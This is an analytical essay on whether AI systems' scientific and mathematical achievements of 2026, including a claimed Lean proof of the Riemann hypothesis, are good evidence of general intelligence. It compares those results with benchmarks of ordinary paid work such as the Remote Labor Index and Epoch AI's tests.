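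One was the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. Dim violet light can do this where bright red light can't, which is hard to explain if light is a continuous wave. Einstein proposed that light comes in separate packets of energy, and that violet packets carry more energy than red ones. According to Zhang, Hla's model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is quite close to Einstein's idea. But it didn't develop the idea, and most of its answers only imitated the language of old physics books. Mentat quotes Hla as calling the near misses "sophisticated plausibility matching rather than genuine physical intuition".

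This failure is weak evidence of what a large modern model could do, because such a model may train on over 450 times as much text as Hla's did. Models as small as his also make mistakes on much easier problems. If Hla's model had also failed ordinary nineteenth-century physics exercises, its failure to invent quantum mechanics would hardly be surprising.

A success would also have been hard to interpret. Hla gave the model Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift, which contains a large part of the solution. Even choosing the photoelectric effect is a hint, because in 1900 it was one of many odd results, and a physicist had to guess which of them mattered.

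The computer scientist Nick Levine and his colleagues chose a later date and trained a model on texts from before 1930. They found that it could sometimes correctly answer questions about the 1950s. Later information can enter such training data because some old documents carry the wrong date and others pick up newer material when libraries digitise them. A reprint of an 1890 textbook may have a preface from 1960 that mentions Einstein. A few such pages could ruin the test, because a single paragraph can describe a theory that took years to discover.

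Stricter filtering keeps out more later knowledge, but it also leaves less text to train on, which makes the model weaker. Researchers can check for leaks by asking the model about later events, as Levine's group did, but a model that knows nothing else about the 1950s might still have read a sentence about curved space. Testing models on questions that are still open avoids leakage, but then nobody can look up whether the answer is right.

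### Whether language models can make the jump

Some researchers doubt that more text would help. Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind, which Hassabis runs, argues in *LLMs can't jump* (2026) that language models lack one of the three kinds of inference that science requires. He takes the three kinds from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who distinguished them by what a person starts with and what they conclude.

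| Inference | Start with | Conclude | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | A rule and a case | The result | Rain wets the street, and it rained, so the street is wet |
| Induction | Many cases and results | The rule | The street was wet after every rainy night, so rain wets the street |
| Abduction | A surprising result, often with a rule | The case, or a new rule | The street is wet, and rain wets streets, so it probably rained |

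Only deduction guarantees a true conclusion from true premises. The street in the last example might be wet because a pipe burst. Zahavy argues that language models have mastered induction by finding patterns in data and are rapidly mastering deduction. He says they can't make the "jump" from experience to new basic assumptions, which he regards as abduction.

His case study is general relativity. In Newton's physics, an object has an inertial mass $m_i$, which is how hard it is to accelerate, and a gravitational mass $m_g$, which is how strongly gravity pulls on it. A falling object obeys

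$$m_i a = m_g g, \qquad\text{so}\qquad a = \frac{m_g}{m_i}\,g,$$

where $a$ is its acceleration and $g$ is the strength of gravity. Experiments had shown that the two masses were equal to about one part in a billion, which is why everything falls at the same rate. Newton's theory didn't explain the equality.

Einstein explained why inertial and gravitational mass are equal by imagining a physicist in a closed lift accelerating through empty space. When she lets go of a hammer and a feather, the floor reaches both at once, so they seem to her to fall together. She can't tell this from gravity. Einstein concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally the same, so the two masses must be equal.

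Zahavy thinks induction couldn't have led to this idea because Newton's laws left almost no error for a better theory to remove. The one known anomaly was a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet they called Vulcan. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had little reason to rebuild physics, and might well have just added Vulcan to its existing model.

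Deduction couldn't have produced the idea either, because the idea was itself a new assumption. Zahavy accepts that a model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive the rest. It might even have done so faster than Einstein. In 1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann rejected nearly correct equations because they wrongly concluded that the equations didn't agree with Newton's law for weak gravity. Einstein took two more years to correct the mistake, which a machine could have caught by checking that step carefully.

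Zahavy believes the missing ability depends on physical experience. Einstein said that words seemed to play no part in his thinking, and he got the idea by imagining what a falling person would feel. Zahavy is therefore hopeful about world models, AI systems that simulate an environment and let a user or another program act in it. The user or program could cut the lift's cable in the simulation and observe what happens.

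The argument shows that general relativity took more than fitting data and deriving theorems, but it is much less convincing as proof that language models are "structurally incapable" of the extra step. Einstein's memories describe how one person reached one theory, and a machine might reach it differently. People have also written a great deal about falling, lifts and the feeling of weight, so a model can reason about these things from descriptions. Zahavy himself thinks a model could notice from the literature that Newton's physics conflicted with the theory of electromagnetism, which was one of the reasons Einstein started looking for a new theory.

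Abduction also covers several skills, and a system can have some without the others. Proposing the planet Vulcan was a sensible abduction, because the same reasoning about the odd orbit of Uranus had led astronomers to Neptune. Zahavy says solving ARC puzzles takes an abductive leap, since the solver has to guess a hidden rule from two to five examples. The best AI systems probably already beat the average person at such puzzles, so his claim must be about the rarer kind of abduction that replaces a field's basic concepts.

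*LLMs Can See the Smoke* (July 2026) suggests that models still had trouble with harder forms of ordinary abduction. In its test, models had to work back from discrepancies to the hidden changes that caused them. When several changes interacted, the models often found only some of them, and more time to reason seemed to help only a little. A car mechanic makes the same mistake when he replaces a worn battery but misses the faulty alternator that keeps draining it. An advantage of this kind of test is that the researchers know the true causes, because they planted them, and no model can have read about them.

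Mathematics provides the best evidence against Zahavy. In May 2026 an AI system refuted a conjecture Paul Erdős had made 80 years earlier. Sendhil Mullainathan, an MIT economist and computer scientist whom Zhang quotes, called this a real conceptual advance because the system introduced some small new abstractions instead of relying on brute search, though it still combined ideas from the existing literature. AI systems solved more famous problems that autumn. These results don't refute Zahavy's proposal about world models, which he restricts to the physical sciences. But he also says that the jump is necessary in every field. If a model can invent useful concepts in mathematics, it is harder to believe that its design prevents it from doing so in physics.

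### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

Mullainathan is less impressed by what AI systems learn from physical data. He, Keyon Vafa and colleagues gave an AI model simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity,

$$F = \frac{G\,m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

in which the force $F$ between two bodies depends on their masses, $m_1$ and $m_2$, and the distance $r$ between them. $G$ is the same everywhere. The researchers wanted to know whether the model would find this law. It did learn regularities in the orbits, but it came up with a different law of gravity for each planetary system, and all of them were wrong.

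A wrong law can survive when it is tested on planets at similar distances. Suppose two planets orbit at distances of 1 and 1.1. A force that weakens in proportion to distance falls by 9% between them, and one that weakens with the square of the distance falls by 17%. A model could compensate for this small difference by adjusting another number. The mistake would become obvious only with a planet ten times as far away, where the first law gives a force ten times as strong as the second.

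In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa compares the difference between prediction and understanding to the difference between Kepler's work and Newton's. Kepler's ellipses and Newton's theory of gravity both predict where Mars will be, but Newton's theory also applies to new problems, such as the tides or the path of a cannonball. Mullainathan says that researchers "know how to test whether an algorithm predicts well" but also need a way to test whether it has understood. One such test is to give the system a new task that depends on the same law.

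Zhang dates the experiment to July 2026, but Zahavy had already cited it in January as a 2025 conference paper. The model it tested had learned from orbits, whereas today's language models can state Newton's law because it was in their training text. The experiment therefore shows that accurate prediction is poor evidence of discovery, but it doesn't show that newer systems couldn't do better. The researchers asked only whether AI had found such laws so far.

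### Choosing experiments

A scientist who suspects that two laws fit the same data looks for an experiment that will distinguish between them. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested this skill in *TasteVal*, using eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. A separate coding program, the same in every case, ran the experiments so that programming skill would not be mistaken for good judgement.

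Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts for comparison. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each problem, so it needed about 43% as much experimentation to get equally far. The models' efficiency had doubled roughly every three months since December 2025. If that trend was steady, the models available when SGI-Bench came out were about a tenth as efficient, which is a good reason not to rely on the older scores.

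This is stronger evidence about discovery than any exam result, because the model had to decide what to find out next. It also counts against the idea that language models can only derive consequences and repeat patterns. But AI research suits a machine unusually well, because its experiments are computer runs that give a numerical result, and developers can use similar problems for training. A marine biologist, by contrast, may not find out until the following summer that she put her instruments in a bad place. Jaffe and Sherburn also supplied the eight problems, so the result doesn't show that the model could tell which problems were worth solving.

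### New proteins and a new formula

In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026), OpenAI described laboratory tests of new proteins designed to bind to chosen target molecules, as many drugs do. Proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed signs of binding to all five targets. UA.News, summarising a report in *Nature*, said about 11% of the designs succeeded.

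One success in nine attempts can be useful, because a laboratory can make many candidates and keep the ones that work. The result is relevant to general intelligence because GPT-6.2, unlike AlphaFold, is a general-purpose model. It designed proteins by reasoning and writing code, and it can also draft a contract. However, the success wasn't due to GPT-6.2 alone, since specialised biology models helped to supply the proteins' sequences and choose the candidates, and people chose the targets.

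Physicists and an OpenAI model divided the work in a similar way for a physics result from February 2026, described in a review by Anthropic (2026). The physicists realised that a certain amplitude, a quantity used to calculate how likely particles are to interact in a given way, wasn't zero. The model then found a simple general formula behind the complicated expressions for the amplitude. A much easier example of finding a general formula is noticing that 1 + 3 = 4 and 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, and guessing that the first $n$ odd numbers add up to $n^2$.

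The physicists' method has since worked for gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity, so the advance was useful. According to Anthropic's review, though, the paper would have been interesting even without the simpler formula, because the main discovery was that the amplitude wasn't zero. People made that discovery, but the model showed that it could form a good conjecture, which takes more than deduction. It did so in a setting where all the relevant information was already in the symbols.

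### Where science still needs judges

Programs and instruments can now check whether code gives the right output, a formula holds or a protein binds. Researchers can also check an explanation of a problem if they planted its causes themselves. According to Wei's verifier's law, these tasks are also the easiest to train AI to do.

In *Testing LLMs on superconductivity research questions*, researchers from Google and Cornell University asked six AI systems expert-level questions about high-temperature superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance at higher temperatures than most superconductors do. Physicists still disagree about how these materials work, so a panel of specialists scored the answers on several criteria. The two best systems drew only on a closed collection of quality-controlled sources, so their success may owe as much to the people who chose the sources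 as to the systems' reasoning. A panel that sees only the answers can't easily tell how much each contributed.

Hassabis said in Bengaluru that taste in choosing questions is probably the hardest thing in science, and that it separates great scientists from good ones. Govindan Rangarajan, the director of IISc, said at the same event that training a model on many people's preferences tends to average them out. He suggested that a model might instead learn taste as an apprentice to one outstanding scientist. If he is right about training, tests that average a panel's marks have the same weakness, because they favour ideas that most judges already like.

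Einstein's 1913 draft of general relativity would have been a difficult case for such a panel. Its ten complicated equations had no clear geometric meaning and gave the wrong orbit for Mercury. The judges would have been right to mark it down as a theory, although many of the principles behind it survived in the final version of 1915. Astronomers did not test even the final version by measuring how much the Sun bends starlight until 1919.

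## AI's mathematical results of 2026 beside its performance at ordinary work

Between May and November 2026, AI systems went from settling their first fairly famous conjecture to proving the best-known one in mathematics. The year is therefore a rough test of whether scientific reasoning is a good sign of general intelligence. If it is, systems that prove famous conjectures should also do well at ordinary paid work, or begin to soon afterwards. AI improved greatly at such work over the same period but still fell short of professionals on most tasks. Because AI improved at nearly everything that year, the results can't show that progress in mathematics predicted progress elsewhere.

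### From one conjecture to hundreds of results

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Four points can form five such pairs, if they are the corners of two equilateral triangles that share a side. Seven points can form twelve, if they are the corners and centre of a regular hexagon. Erdős conjectured that the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. More exactly, for any $\varepsilon > 0$, however small, there are at most

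$$n^{1+\varepsilon}$$

pairs once $n$ is large enough. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes the problem as both simple to explain and mathematically deep.

OpenAI used a general-purpose model that it had not trained specifically for mathematics or built to search through proof strategies, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. This makes the result better evidence of general intelligence than AlphaGeometry's success, because the same model could at least attempt other kinds of work. But a general-purpose model may still have had a great deal of practice at mathematics.

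OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August, includes new limits on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space and the disproof of a long-standing conjecture about groups. Finding the solutions cost about $2,000 in computing at the company's prices. People then prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model turned each argument into a formal proof.

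In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air flow, and the problem is whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds that become infinite. OpenAI proved that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Live Science (2026) reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, which is about a century of work for one agent running day and night.

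It is disputed how much of this was the agents' own idea. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that hours before the announcement, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had described his own progress with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. Their work built on a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his work with Alpöge, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. If people had already found the method, the proof is good evidence of the agents' technical ability but weaker evidence of their judgement.

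On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds of results at once. News reports give different totals, mainly because some count results and others count papers. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports 722 papers in 372 groups. OpenAI counts 372 results, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), so each group seems to be one result. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) gives 719 papers, which is consistent with 722 because OpenAI had by then removed three over a sign error. A figure of 706 has also circulated without explanation. The count of 372 results is therefore the best measure of what the model achieved.

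*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the results fully solve a problem and another 27% solve special cases, or about 234 and 100 results. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it fully solved about 6% of them. No person could have solved nearly that many, especially since each result took the equivalent of about three hours of ordinary computing on the company's most expensive ChatGPT plan. Almost all the results came from one agent and one prompt. Only 21% were counterexamples, so the model did more than search for single objects that break a rule.

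### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns prime numbers, those with no factors except one and themselves. There are 78,498 primes below one million, and a standard formula estimates 78,628. The hypothesis guarantees that the formula's error always stays small. Its usual statement is that certain zeros of a function, the Riemann zeta function, all lie on one line, but an equivalent version is that

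$$|\pi(x) - \mathrm{li}(x)| < \frac{\sqrt{x}\,\ln x}{8\pi} \qquad \text{for every } x \ge 2657,$$

where $\pi(x)$ is the number of primes up to $x$ and $\mathrm{li}(x)$ is the formula's estimate. At one million, the limit is about 550 and the actual error is about 130. A computer can check any particular number in this way, but only a proof can cover them all.

As of August, Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis. It did improve a related result, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros lie on the critical line, and Claude raised this bound to 67.2%.

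On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the whole hypothesis and a generalised version of it. He released only a formal proof in Lean, with about 17 million lines of code in 175,187 files, and no ordinary paper. Maier (2026) adds in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the formal proof contains around 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no explanatory comments.

No one could read all this, but computers could check it. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof on four grounds:

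1. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
2. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the final theorem was exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the steps.

The comparison with Mathlib matters because a proof can be valid and still prove the wrong thing. If somebody defined "the Riemann hypothesis" as the statement that 1 + 1 = 2, Lean would accept a one-line proof of it. The checkers could also have bugs, but two of them come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof. The proof is correct, and Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, found no errors in a separate check of the nearly 1.5 million definitions and intermediate results on which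 the theorems depend.

The proof's length is a poor guide to its difficulty. Alpöge's announcement mentioned a written explanation of more than 250,000 pages, and many people took the figure seriously. Adrien (2026) reports in *Hypothèse de Riemann* that Alpöge said on 23 November that it had been a joke. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the real length at 60,000 pages and quotes Alpöge's guess that most of the material would prove unnecessary. His guess was confirmed for the code on 25 November, when Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, published a version with about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. Rubinstein found that it proves the same theorems and passes the same kinds of check.

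### What Alpöge contributed

Alpöge and Claude shared the work, so the proof is not simply something a machine did alone. According to Maier, it descends from Stepanov's method, which mathematicians had used to prove a simpler relative of the hypothesis. In outline, the method limits the number of points on a curve by constructing a polynomial that is zero at each of them many times over. A polynomial of degree $d$ has at most $d$ zeros, counting repeats. If it is zero $m$ times at each of $N$ points, then

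$$mN \le d, \qquad\text{so}\qquad N \le \frac{d}{m}.$$

For example, if a polynomial of degree 100 has a zero repeated ten times at every point in a set, the set has at most ten points. If the zeros of a polynomial of the same degree repeat more often, the limit is lower.

The difficulty is that whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to a repeated zero. Mathematicians detect repeated zeros by differentiating the polynomial, but nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number such as 7. Alpöge had two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to a similar situation in the real problem. He says in the announcement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line". Claude suggested imitating repeated zeros with a chain of theta lifts, which are operations that turn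 one highly symmetrical function into another. For a sum over primes up to $X$, the chain would have about $\sqrt{X}$ links, so a sum up to one million would need about a thousand.

Mowshowitz notes that the timeline starts on 6 October, with a result about Stepanov's method from OpenAI's release, and ends on 16 November. Alpöge therefore chose the problem and the general approach, an OpenAI model supplied a starting point, and Claude did most of the technical work and supplied the step Alpöge found most surprising.

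A doctoral student who did what Claude did would deserve a lot of credit, but the supervisor would have made some of the most important decisions, and we couldn't tell from the thesis whether the student would have made them well. The October results are better evidence of what a model can do by itself, since almost all of them came from a single prompt, but people chose those problems too.

### How AI did at ordinary work

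A proof checker can verify a proof, but a person has to judge most other work. The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests AI agents on real projects that freelancers have completed for pay, such as an animation or a set of architectural drawings. The agent gets the client's instructions and files. Human evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's, and its score is the share of projects on which they judge its work at least as good.

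In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% in November 2026, and that Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

This is a large improvement, but the scoring makes it look more sudden than it probably was. An agent gets no credit for an animation with nine good scenes and one in which a character's arm disappears. As with the multi-step questions in SGI-Bench, moderate progress on each part can therefore sharply raise the share of finished projects. If every project had ten independent requirements, raising an agent's success rate on each requirement from 69% to 91.5% would raise the share of projects it finished from about 2.5% to about 41%.

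Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own research and reported the results on 17 November in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Staff graded the answers by hand against the standard they expect of an employee. No model reached that standard on any task, but Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of it and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. Two Claude models did as well as a contractor would at analysing a data centre.

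On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, and a model that can't recognise better work is unlikely to revise its own.

| | October mathematics release | Remote Labor Index | Epoch AI's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | About 4,000 open problems | Freelance projects | Research group's own work |
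| Standard | A valid proof | At least as good as a professional's work | What the group expects of its staff |
| Who or what judges | Mathematicians, and Lean for 42% of papers | Human evaluators | Staff, by hand |
| Result | 372 full or partial solutions | 41.3% for the best model | No task up to standard; best average 82% |

The percentages in these tests are not comparable, because solving 6% of a list of major open problems is an extraordinary achievement, while completing 41% of freelance projects would be a poor record for a freelancer. Mathematicians can also ignore failed attempts. OpenAI could discard more than 3,600 of them and publish the rest of its results, but someone who hires an agent to plan an office move needs the first plan to work.

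The mathematical results and the work scores also came from different models. The unit distance result, the October results and the Riemann proof came from models that the companies had not released, while Epoch AI and Anthropic reported work scores for models that customers could use. Nobody has published work scores for the model that proved the Riemann hypothesis, so how well it does office work is unknown, and it may do better than Fable 5.2.

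### Whether the mathematics came first

A mathematical result can give early warning of improvement at ordinary work only if it comes first, and in 2026 the order depends on which result we pick. The unit distance result came almost six months before Fable 5.2's score on the Remote Labor Index, but the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came 11 days after that score. The two scores on the index are 13 months apart, so they don't show when most of the improvement happened. Some of it came before Fable 5.2, since older models had already reached about 21%.

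Even detailed monthly scores would not settle the matter if both skills simply rose throughout the year. Suppose that mathematics and office work each improve by one point a month for 13 months, and that each also varies at random by about one point, for unrelated reasons. The months contribute a variance of 14 to both scores and the random variation adds 1 to each, so the expected correlation is roughly

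$$\frac{14}{14 + 1} \approx 0.93.$$

Performance at office work still has a correlation of about 0.89 with performance in mathematics three months earlier, though only ten months overlap. The correlation is the same when mathematics is compared with the office work of three months earlier, so each skill seems to predict the other equally well. The shared trend produces both correlations, and neither skill affects the other.

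Departures from the trend would be more informative. If mathematical ability predicts other abilities, a company unusually far ahead in mathematics should later be ahead in ordinary work. OpenAI had produced most of the celebrated results by October, but in November Anthropic's Fable 5.2 was well ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra on Epoch AI's tasks, although the two models were about level on its general index of benchmark scores. This is slight evidence against treating mathematical results as an early sign of ability at ordinary work. It also fits the "Claudiness" pattern in older scores, where models unusually good at computer work tended to be weaker at the hardest mathematics.

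The comparison still covers only two companies, and a month is a short wait. Anthropic also produced the Riemann proof soon afterwards, so its unreleased models may have been as good at mathematics as OpenAI's all along.

### Warning sign or narrow talent

The proof surprised even people who had followed the earlier results. Häggström (2026) reports in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* that days before, the central estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus was that someone would settle the hypothesis in 2035, and that a month earlier the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050. People have since drawn very different conclusions from the proof.

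Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, regards the news as an alarm. In a statement that Mowshowitz quotes, he says that the Riemann hypothesis was the mathematical result people had most often named in advance as a sign of dangerously advanced AI. He compares the news to a company announcing that it has made a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, which is below weapons grade, by a process that might soon produce weapons-grade material.

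Part of Häggström's argument is about fairness. When AI solved less famous problems, sceptics could reasonably ask whether it was solving only those that happened to be easy for machines. That objection is harder to make about a problem that others chose beforehand. For example, Häggström recalls that Andrew Sutherland of MIT said in 2024 that he would not want to meet an AI that could prove the Riemann Hypothesis. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that when an AI did prove it, he ran checks of the proof with the help of another Anthropic system. Naming a test in advance, as people also did with chess, stops them from choosing it to suit the result, but it doesn't make the test a good one.

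Yudkowsky also argues that the ability might spread. He expects the methods to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. Häggström agrees that mathematics has much in common with AI research, and adds that software engineering and cybersecurity have also advanced enormously. Claude Opus 5.5's efficient choice of experiments in TasteVal supports them on this point. Neither of Yudkowsky's arguments requires AI to be good at everything. A system could speed up AI research while remaining bad at comforting a friend, so the proof could be an excellent warning of danger but only a moderate sign of general intelligence.

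One reply is that the hypothesis was easier than people had thought. Häggström quotes an answer from Nate Soares, who shares Yudkowsky's fears. Soares accepts the point but says that far more efficient AI methods may then also be easier to find than expected. That is a fair reason to worry, but the two problems may not be alike. Mathematicians may have overestimated the difficulty of the hypothesis because no person could combine so many areas of number theory, and a better training method might not require that breadth.

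The journalist Kai Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, takes the alarm seriously but suggests that the intelligence needed for the proof may not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding. If so, AI might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding or produce a podcast. Williams does not claim to know which view is right.

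The gap could exist because some ordinary work is hard to practise and mark reliably. When someone plans a wedding, for example, the families may disagree about the guest list, the caterer may cancel, and the only real test of the plan is the wedding itself. A model can't practise on ten thousand weddings and receive a reliable mark for each. The training experiments also fit Williams's suggestion, because practice at mathematics usually improved programming but did little for law or medicine.

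The Remote Labor Index is evidence against a strong version of the suggestion. It tests AI on freelance projects, including design, video and other work far from number theory, and the best score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% while AI was also improving at mathematics. The models therefore became broader, but the improvement in mathematics may not have been the cause, because separate training for each kind of work could produce this result as easily as a shared ability could.

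In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) compares the proof to "Move 37", a brilliant and unexpected move that Google DeepMind's AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. He thinks we will remember the proof as the moment AI overtook people in arguably the hardest kind of thinking. The comparison also shows, perhaps unintentionally, that a narrow system can do something brilliant, since AlphaGo could only play Go. The mathematical systems of 2026 are much less narrow, but we know this from the other things such models can do, not from the brilliance of the proof.

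### Moving the goalposts

In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine* (2026), Häggström describes a fellow researcher who told him, less than a week after the announcement, that AI has no real creativity because it has never come up with a question as good as the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström calls this moving the goalposts. He also points out that the new standard is nearly impossible to meet, because a question becomes famous only after mathematicians have spent years on it, and the best models have been able to do independent mathematical research for less than a year.

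He is right about that standard, but by the same rule, no mathematician who finished a doctorate last year would be creative either. In a fairer test, experts would rate new questions from people and machines without knowing the source of each.

But not every further requirement moves the goalposts. Demis Hassabis said in February 2026, before any of these results, that choosing good questions is probably the hardest thing in science. Minsky said in 1970 that he expected a general machine to be able to grease a car and play office politics. The Remote Labor Index appeared by October 2025, seven months before the unit distance result, and anyone who said then that AI must do well on it isn't moving the goalposts by saying so now. The charge is fair only against people who would have accepted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as decisive before they saw one.

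### Checking and understanding

Many mathematicians were unhappy with the results for a different reason. On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, including Tao, published a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but objected to companies using famous problems as benchmarks, because solving them is only a stand-in for the real goal of understanding.

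In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede say that a proof should also be intelligible and shareable, which they think is missing from AI's work. For most of history, a person who proved a new theorem had to understand the ideas that made it true and could explain them to others, who could then check the argument for themselves. A machine can check a formal proof even if no one understands it.

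Adding the numbers from 1 to 100 shows the difference. We can pair 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on, which gives 50 pairs that each add up to 101, for a total of 5,050. A computer could instead write out all 99 additions. Both arguments are correct, but only the pairing shows why the total is 5,050 and how to add the numbers from 1 to 1,000.

Most of this objection concerns the aims of mathematics. Whether people understand a proof depends partly on the people, so a brilliant argument is no less intelligent because its readers can't follow it. The Fields medallists accept that AI can solve major problems. Even if they are right that the companies are harming mathematics, the results are just as strong as evidence of what the systems can do.

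The objection does bear on intelligence in one respect, because a long proof is weaker evidence that a machine understands the ideas than that a person does. A machine can find new results through a vast search, as AlphaEvolve does. In a March interview that Williams quotes, Tao said that mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because they are fairly sure that "a new type of mathematics has to be created" or a new connection found. If experts find such ideas in Claude's proof, it will be evidence of discovery as well as deduction. Claude's chain of theta lifts looks like a new connection, but Williams says the proof is too long and rough to tell yet what new ideas it contains.

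Some AI proofs are less obscure, and people can learn from them. One of the October results was the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement than the Riemann hypothesis, which holds that the zeros lie at least a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they could lie. Human experts have worked through that proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), and one mathematician called its implications "staggering".

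Explaining a proof is a separate skill from proving, and it is more like ordinary work. The writer has to decide what matters, leave out the rest and guess what readers already know. The long written version of the Riemann proof did this badly. Alpöge remarked that its first theorem began by observing that a number other than one half must be either larger or smaller than one half. Similarly, the models in Epoch AI's test struggled to pick out the key findings of their research.

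This may be changing quickly. Sernau's group and Claude took only five days to produce the shorter versions of the code, including one of about 300,000 lines meant to be easier to read. Rubinstein has used Claude and two other AI systems to draft a guide to the argument in the style of a classical textbook. The 22 November version has 265 pages and reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen statements, none of which it yet proves in full.
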